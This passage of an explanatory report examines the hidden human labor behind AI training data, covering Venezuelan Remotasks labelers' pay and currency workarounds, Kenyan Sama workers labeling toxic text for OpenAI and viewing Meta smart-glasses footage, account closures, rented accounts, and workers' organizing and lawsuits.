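Scale struggled to get money to Remotasks workers in Venezuela, who had to convert their earnings into a form that shops would accept. At one point the company switched from PayPal to AirTM, a Mexican digital wallet that works better with bolivars.

AirTM holds its users' money in AirUSD, its own currency, which is pegged to the dollar and can't leave the site. To withdraw 10 AirUSD, a labeler has to find another user who will take them and send the same value in another form, such as a bank deposit in bolivars. Posada reports that AirTM charged 1.25% for this, or about 12 cents on $10. In June 2021, PayPal's fee for Venezuelans started at 0.89% and rose with the amount, to more than 5% on a transfer of $100.

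Many workers then moved the money to a third service with lower fees, such as Binance, and from there to a local broker who exchanged it for bolivars. *Where does AI come from* (2025) also lists black-market dealers among these middlemen. Workers constantly worried about fraud, and they could also lose money to commissions at each step or to changes in the exchange rate while they looked for a buyer.

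The wallets also require proof of identity. AirTM used facial recognition to compare a selfie with an official document. Roberto, a Black worker whom Posada interviewed, waited a month for verification while moderators threatened to close unverified accounts. Posada notes that the technology has been less accurate for people with darker skin. Another worker, Andrés, had no passport and got his pay through a wallet in his cousin's name.

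Despite these problems, most workers were better off with digital dollars than with bolivars because they could save money in the wallets, which was almost impossible in a currency that lost value by the hour. Some also speculated. Eduardo put $50, about half a month's earnings, into Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. His investment doubled, but he lost part of the gain when prices fell in May 2021.

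### How workers help each other

Facebook and Discord groups like the ones where the Roomba screenshots appeared are a normal part of the job. Workers set up one such group, Microworkers Venezuela, on Facebook in 2019. By 2023 it had 3,632 members, Juana Torres reports in Global Labour Column (2024). Members write guides and tutorials for one another and chat about their lives while they wait for tasks. Some spend 12 to 15 hours a day, seven days a week, waiting and working.

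The guides matter because clients usually write their instructions in English, and most of the workers Posada interviewed knew little English. A good guide explains the task in Spanish and answers the questions that come up. Writing one probably requires describing or showing the client's data.

Other groups are small and private. Some charge $3 to $5 a month and check each applicant's identity and home address, so that members can trade currency without being cheated. They also run bots that alert members when a task appears, because some tasks are gone within seconds. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, the Appen labeler in Colombia, told Hao and Hernández about a group whose members share links to their tasks. Appen sends different tasks to different people, and sharing the links lets everyone claim some of the work. Fuentes also had a browser extension that sounded an alarm for new tasks, and she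 left it on at night.

Cierpe and Tubaro (2025), in *Uninvited Protagonists*, used a survey and interviews to study what this kind of support makes possible. Workers received it from family and close friends nearby, and from people they knew only online. The researchers found workers getting by (resilience), bending the system to their advantage (reworking) and, less often, confronting it (resistance).

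Workers probably resist so rarely mainly because they depend on the platforms. When one platform closed its pay-per-hour program, some of its workers proposed a strike on Facebook. Posada writes that nothing came of it because they relied too heavily on the income. Torres found that members of Microworkers Venezuela didn't discuss their working conditions or unionizing.

Families also share the work. In *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, Posada (2026) describes a couple he calls María and Rogelio, who lost their livelihoods in Colombia during the pandemic and returned to Venezuela. Their 13-year-old son opened the family's first account, on Hive rather than Remotasks, and labeled street scenes on an old Canaima computer until he had earned 18 cents. Soon the parents and children were all labeling. In December 2020 they made $20 in one day, their best ever, from a Hive task called "Beast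 Mode", in which they labeled objects in apartments filmed from ground level. The footage could have come from any company developing a household robot. By the summer of 2021 the family was making less than $5 a week on Hive, which was too little to withdraw.

### Fewer tasks, and pay in 2025 and 2026

Scale had expanded to other regions during the pandemic, and Venezuela's share of Remotasks logins was already falling when Hao and Hernández published. Generative AI then changed what clients wanted. Workers and researchers said in Rest of World's *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them* that jobs had become scarce and badly paid. INET's *Venezuela*, a commentary drawing on Hao's book *Empire of AI*, attributes this to models that can produce their own training data. Companies therefore need fewer simple labels, and they have shifted toward specialized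 evaluation work.

That shift has not helped most people who used to draw boxes around cars. Rojas (2025), in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, reported for the news agency AFP that Scale's newer site, Outlier, has listed work at $30 to $50 an hour for experts in subjects such as biology. Many Venezuelan labelers have degrees. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) describes university-trained engineers and scientists doing low-paid data tasks, and found that this work was the main income for three-quarters of the Venezuelan data workers it surveyed. But an engineer who has spent years on simple tasks may not have the English or the credentials that the better-paid jobs require.

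For those still on Remotasks, finding a task can take most of the day. In *From Double to Triple Burden*, Mushro (2025) describes a 34-year-old mother of two in Caracas who logs on at four in the morning because all the tasks can be gone 15 minutes later. If she gets one, a reviewer may reject her work hours later and leave her unpaid. Mushro also surveyed 30 labelers in Latin America between May and August 2025, and half said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently. This result is a sign of a problem but can't reliably show its size, because the sample is very small and Mushro is affiliated with Sapien, a labeling company.

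In 2025, Fuentes was earning 5 to 25 cents a task on five platforms. She told Rojas that a former employer, which a nondisclosure agreement prevents her from naming, owed her about $900 for three months' work after an update to its payroll software. That is roughly $300 a month, about what she earned in her best period on Appen a few years earlier, when she averaged $70 a week.

Nobody seems to have published a newer average hourly figure for Venezuela than Park's 90 cents. The closest is the International Labour Organization's (2025) median of $2.57 an hour, but it covers all kinds of online platform work across Latin America and the Caribbean, including much better paid work than labeling.

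Scale told Rojas that its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage in every country where it operates. This standard is very low in Venezuela, where INET puts the minimum wage at $1.48 a month, or less than one cent an hour for a full-time worker.

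## What has other reporting on hidden AI labor found?

Most other journalists who investigate AI labor have started with the workers, asking what a client paid for labels and how much of that money reached the people who made them. They used payslips, contracts and company chat rooms as well as interviews, so they found out more about pay than Guo did. They found out less about whose data the workers were looking at, which Guo investigated by tracing 15 leaked pictures back to the homes they came from. Two Swedish newspapers came closer to her subject in February 2026, when annotators in Kenya told them what they had seen in footage from Meta's smart glasses.

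### Harmful text for ChatGPT

OpenAI trained its early language models on hundreds of billions of words scraped from the internet, and the models sometimes repeated its most toxic content. To block such text before it reached ChatGPT users, OpenAI built a detector trained on labeled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. People had to read and label these examples. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing company whose labelers in Kenya are employees rather than independent contractors.

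Perrigo (2023) reported on this work for TIME in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, published the same month as Guo's second Roomba article. He reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents from OpenAI and Sama, including payslips, and interviewed four of the roughly three dozen people on the project. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, while the labelers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance.

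Sama told TIME that workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not say which jobs paid near the top of that range. It said the $12.50 an hour OpenAI paid also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. By Sama's figures, OpenAI paid between three and nine times what a worker took home, though the difference includes those costs as well as any profit.

Three employees said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama said the number was 70, or one every eight minutes or just under. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long and described child abuse or torture in graphic detail. All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally, and that counseling was rare because of the pressure to keep working. Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said it had set no productivity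 targets and understood that workers could refuse material without penalty.

In February 2022, Sama started a pilot project to collect violent and sexual images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, and a billing document listed some under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images, blamed a miscommunication and said it had not opened the files. Within weeks, Sama canceled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Most of the labelers moved to projects without the $70 monthly bonus for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. One labeler recalled telling managers that the work had been "a way to provide for our families".

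### Falling and missing pay on Remotasks

Sama's labelers at least had a monthly salary, unlike Remotasks workers in the same city. For *AI Is a Lot of Work*, a joint investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, Dzieza (2023) interviewed more than two dozen annotators around the world. Those in Kenya said that Remotasks paid an average of about $5 to $10 an hour when it arrived. By early 2023 they were earning $1 to $3 an hour, while annotators in the United States generally earned $10 to $25.

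Scale told Dzieza that its economists consider the project, the skills it requires and the regional cost of living to ensure "fair and competitive compensation". Former employees described something more like surge pricing, in which the rate depends on how many annotators are available and how quickly the client needs the data. Both descriptions may be accurate, but under surge pricing, recruiting more annotators in a poor country pushes down the pay of those already working there.

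Dzieza also signed up himself. One task was to label clothing in social media photos, and its instructions had grown to 43 pages. He failed a test question because he didn't know that a dress in a magazine photo counts as real clothing. A shirt's reflection in a mirror also counts. The shirt and its reflection are nearly identical patterns of pixels to the software, which learns badly if labelers mark one and skip the other. Engineers discover such cases one at a time and add a rule for each.

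Workers dealt with these instructions by teaching one another. Victor, who had joined Remotasks as a student in Nairobi, used unofficial WhatsApp groups and video calls to show others how to do new tasks. Venezuelan labelers did much the same on Facebook, which suggests that the Roomba leak had more to do with the nature of the work than with a few careless people in one country. A man Dzieza calls Joe, who trained recruits in Nairobi from 2019, said that their tasks also included identifying rooms in footage from robot vacuums. Dzieza does not name the manufacturer.

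Clients want secrecy, and Dzieza reports that the platforms provide it by using code names and splitting projects into such small pieces that workers rarely know what they are helping to build. Most of the annotators he met didn't know that Remotasks belonged to Scale. The secrecy may protect a client's product plans, but it doesn't protect the privacy of people who appear in the images.

In the Philippines, workers mainly complained about missing pay. For the Washington Post article *Behind the AI boom, an army of workers in ‘digital sweatshops’*, Tan and Cabato (2023) interviewed 36 current and former Remotasks workers. Of these, 34 said the platform had delayed, reduced or canceled payments for finished tasks. Charisse, 23, spent four hours on a task that was supposed to pay $2 and received 30 cents. Jackie, 26, expected $50 for three days' work and got $12. That is $4 a day, below the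 minimum wage of $6 to $10 a day, which varied by region. Others said they sometimes made more than the minimum.

Scale said that payment delays or interruptions were "exceedingly rare". The strongest evidence against this is on the company's messaging platform for Remotasks, which the Post accessed in July 2023. Supervisors there often posted notices of late or missing payments, sometimes several in a month on one project. Unlike the interviews, these notices don't depend on which workers were willing to talk to a reporter, though they don't show what share of payments went wrong. A former employee of Scale's Philippine subsidiary said that executives sometimes had staff tell workers the company was fixing a payment problem that it never fixed. Scale said trained specialists review pay disputes.

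### The accounts closed in March 2024

In March 2024, Remotasks cut off workers in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan, according to a Rest of World report that Gold summarized. Okinyi (2024), in *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers*, reports that Remotasks closed thousands of accounts across African countries. He had worked for both Remotasks and Sama in Nairobi, and he interviewed other workers about how the closure affected them.

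Kenyan labelers told AFP reporter Rojas that the platform had shut them out suddenly and without paying what it owed. Scale acknowledged that it had reduced its presence in Kenya, but said it had closed the accounts because their owners had broken its internal rules, and that it had paid for all completed tasks.

Some Kenyan workers had certainly broken the rules, and several told Dzieza about fake IDs and disguised locations. But individual violations probably don't explain why workers in three countries lost access in the same month. Scale admitted it was shrinking in Kenya, which suggests a business decision. It is harder to judge whether Scale still owes money without the payment records of the closed accounts.

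### Footage from Meta's smart glasses

When Sama gave up content moderation and text labeling in early 2023, it said it would focus on labeling images and video for computer vision. Its later work for Meta included footage from the company's Ray-Ban glasses, which have a camera, microphones and an AI assistant that answers questions about what the wearer is looking at.

In February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten and the Kenyan freelance journalist Naipanoi Lepapa reported what Sama's annotators saw. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), the newspapers spoke to more than 30 Sama employees, who described footage showing bank card details and people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. One worker quoted by Fortune (2026) said, "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies."

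Fortune attributes the footage to users who opt into sharing data for AI training. But users who agree to share data may not know when the camera is on. UploadVR explains that the assistant can capture an image when it wrongly detects the words "Hey Meta", and that a conversational mode available in the United States and Canada can capture video clips. One annotator who had seen people undress doubted that they knew they were recording, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording".

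These accounts closely resemble the Roomba case. In both, a device in a private home recorded intimate moments, including people on the toilet, and a contractor's staff abroad viewed the recordings. iRobot's main defense was that none of the leaked pictures came from customers, but Meta can't make that argument because it sells these glasses to the public.

The evidence also differs, since Guo had the pictures themselves, while the Swedish investigation relied at least partly on what workers said. The BBC reported that workers told the newspapers their office had cameras everywhere and that they couldn't bring in phones. These measures would have made it much harder to post a screenshot on Facebook, as Remotasks workers did from their own computers. But they don't help people who didn't want a stranger in Nairobi to see them undress.

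A lawsuit followed in federal court in California in March 2026. *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse Meta of advertising the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending recordings to contractors who could view and label them. They also allege that some workers saw identifiable faces despite Meta's efforts to anonymize the footage. Meta told Fortune, "We disagree with these allegations and will fight them." Brookman told Guo that US privacy cases mostly rest on deception. Meta's slogan gives the plaintiffs a specific promise to challenge, whereas iRobot said nothing about human viewers.

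On August 31, the plaintiffs widened the case to include bystanders. A light on the glasses shows when the camera is recording. The plaintiffs argue that even a person who notices the glasses and agrees to be filmed can't have consented to overseas workers inspecting the footage, because Meta doesn't tell bystanders about this. The Roomba agreement raised the same consent problem for roommates and guests. In September, The News International reported that more than 70 people were suing over the glasses (*Meta faces lawsuit over Ray-Ban glasses and privacy concerns*, 2026).

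The annotators lost their work soon after speaking out. Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the Swedish report, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). Sama then announced more than 1,000 layoffs in Kenya, WTOP (2026) reported. Meta said that Sama didn't meet its standards, and Sama said that Meta had never notified it of any failure. According to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired*, a Kenyan workers' organization alleged retaliation, and Meta has not directly addressed the accusation. The timing makes the suspicion reasonable but doesn't prove it. iRobot also dropped its contractor soon after a reporter asked questions.

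### Accounts for sale

Sama knew who was working in its offices, but a platform whose workers log in from home may not know who is doing the work, because some workers rent or buy other people's accounts.

Some workers in Kenya use foreign accounts because Outlier, Scale's newer site, pays much more for accounts in Europe or the United States than for Kenyan ones. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* explains how a worker in Nairobi can get the higher rate. Someone in Spain provides an identity document and a phone number to open an account. The worker then connects through a residential proxy, which makes internet traffic appear to come from an ordinary home in Spain, and the two split the earnings.

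AlgorithmWatch's reporters tested this market under false names. One presented himself as a Spanish resident and heard from "Felix", who had a Kenyan phone number, wanted to open an Outlier account in the reporter's name and claimed to prepare ten false accounts a day. The reporter stopped when Outlier's system asked for his photo ID. He also paid $100 for an account he never received. Then, posing as a Romanian account owner, he offered workers 40% of the earnings, and six Kenyans replied. One called this "not bad" but said the owner of a Canadian account gave him 50%.

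Sellers of fake accounts are not reliable sources on how many they sell, and at least one of these sellers was a swindler. But Dzieza had found the same practice on Remotasks two years after the Roomba leak. Victor earned double the Kenyan rate by appearing to work from Malaysia, and another Kenyan ran accounts in several countries and used ChatGPT to finish tasks faster.

AlgorithmWatch concludes that clients no longer know who is working on their projects. It does not discuss confidentiality agreements, but its findings imply that when an account is rented, the owner signs the agreement and the person who looks at the images may have signed nothing. In the Roomba case, Scale could say that the workers who posted the images had broken their agreements with it. With a rented account, the only person who signed may be an owner in Spain who never sees the images. This risk is an inference,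 and AlgorithmWatch reports no leak that happened this way.

The reporters asked Outlier whether such accounts could give malicious people access to sensitive material. Outlier did not answer directly, but said that it verifies every contributor's identity before they start, monitors behavior in real time and deactivates fraudulent accounts. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier said that it had begun to ban many more people. However, the privacy group noyb objects to identity checks and close monitoring in its complaints against Scale. A platform has to collect more data about its workers to be sure who is looking at a client's data.

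### What workers have won, and the companies' defense

Companies argue that people choose this work and that it pays well by local standards. Scale told the Post that it had always designed annotation as "flexible, gig-based work" and was proud of the opportunities on Remotasks. According to WTOP, Sama has said it offered four times the local minimum wage and unlimited mental health support.

Sama's pay comparison is hard to reconcile with pay on the OpenAI project. Kenya has no universal minimum wage, but Perrigo reported that the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time. The most junior labelers took home less than that, and even the highest rate Sama quoted to TIME was only about two and a half times the receptionist minimum. Minimums for other jobs may be lower.

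The argument that workers choose these jobs is stronger. Sama's workers were upset to lose a job that had given one of them recurring visions. Paul, a Remotasks worker in the Philippines, told the Post in July 2023 that he had decided to quit, but a month later he was still working there because he didn't know where else to go. For people with few alternatives, closing a platform can do more harm than bad pay. But this doesn't justify paying Charisse 30 cents for a task she had agreed to do for $2.

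Workers who want to complain also have to work out which company to complain to. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. Google gave AFP a similar answer about GlobalLogic, a US contractor. GlobalLogic fired almost 250 people working on Google's Gemini models in September 2025, after several had complained about pay and conditions. Tech Policy Press reported that the Dutch research center SOMO found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries for data work. Clients can still set terms, and Anthropic told AFP that it requires pay of at least $16 an hour for its labelers.

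Labelers have begun to organize. In October 2025, the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi had 800 members and was about to publish a code of conduct calling for employment contracts, fair pay, breaks and psychological support. It was also considering legal action over the closed Remotasks accounts. Its vice president, Ephantus Kanyugi, had outlined wounds in photographs of corpses and said nobody had offered mental health support. In the United States, workers have sued Scale over unpaid wages, their status as contractors and exposure to traumatic content. Scale declined to discuss the cases but told AFP that it warns workers about sensitive topics and lets them stop at any time.

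Regulators have done less. Philippine officials told the Post they were alarmed by its findings but unsure how to regulate the platform. Leila Chaibi, a left-wing member of the European Parliament, told AFP that neither the European Union's AI rules nor its 2024 directive on platform work, which she helped pass, mentions these workers. The glasses footage led Britain's data protection regulator to write to Meta for information, and WeeTracker reports a privacy investigation in Kenya. Both inquiries concern the handling of personal data rather than the treatment of annotators.

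The most important court ruling so far concerns content moderators, who decide whether to remove posts. Perrigo's 2022 article on Sama's moderators for Facebook led to a lawsuit in Kenya and a successful vote to unionize, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. In 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could be sued there over moderation work it had outsourced, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported. The ruling could matter to labelers too, because it allows a claim against the client and not just the contractor. The moderators are seeking $1.6 billion. Their case was still open in the spring of 2026, and Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, described the dispute over accountability as ongoing that November.
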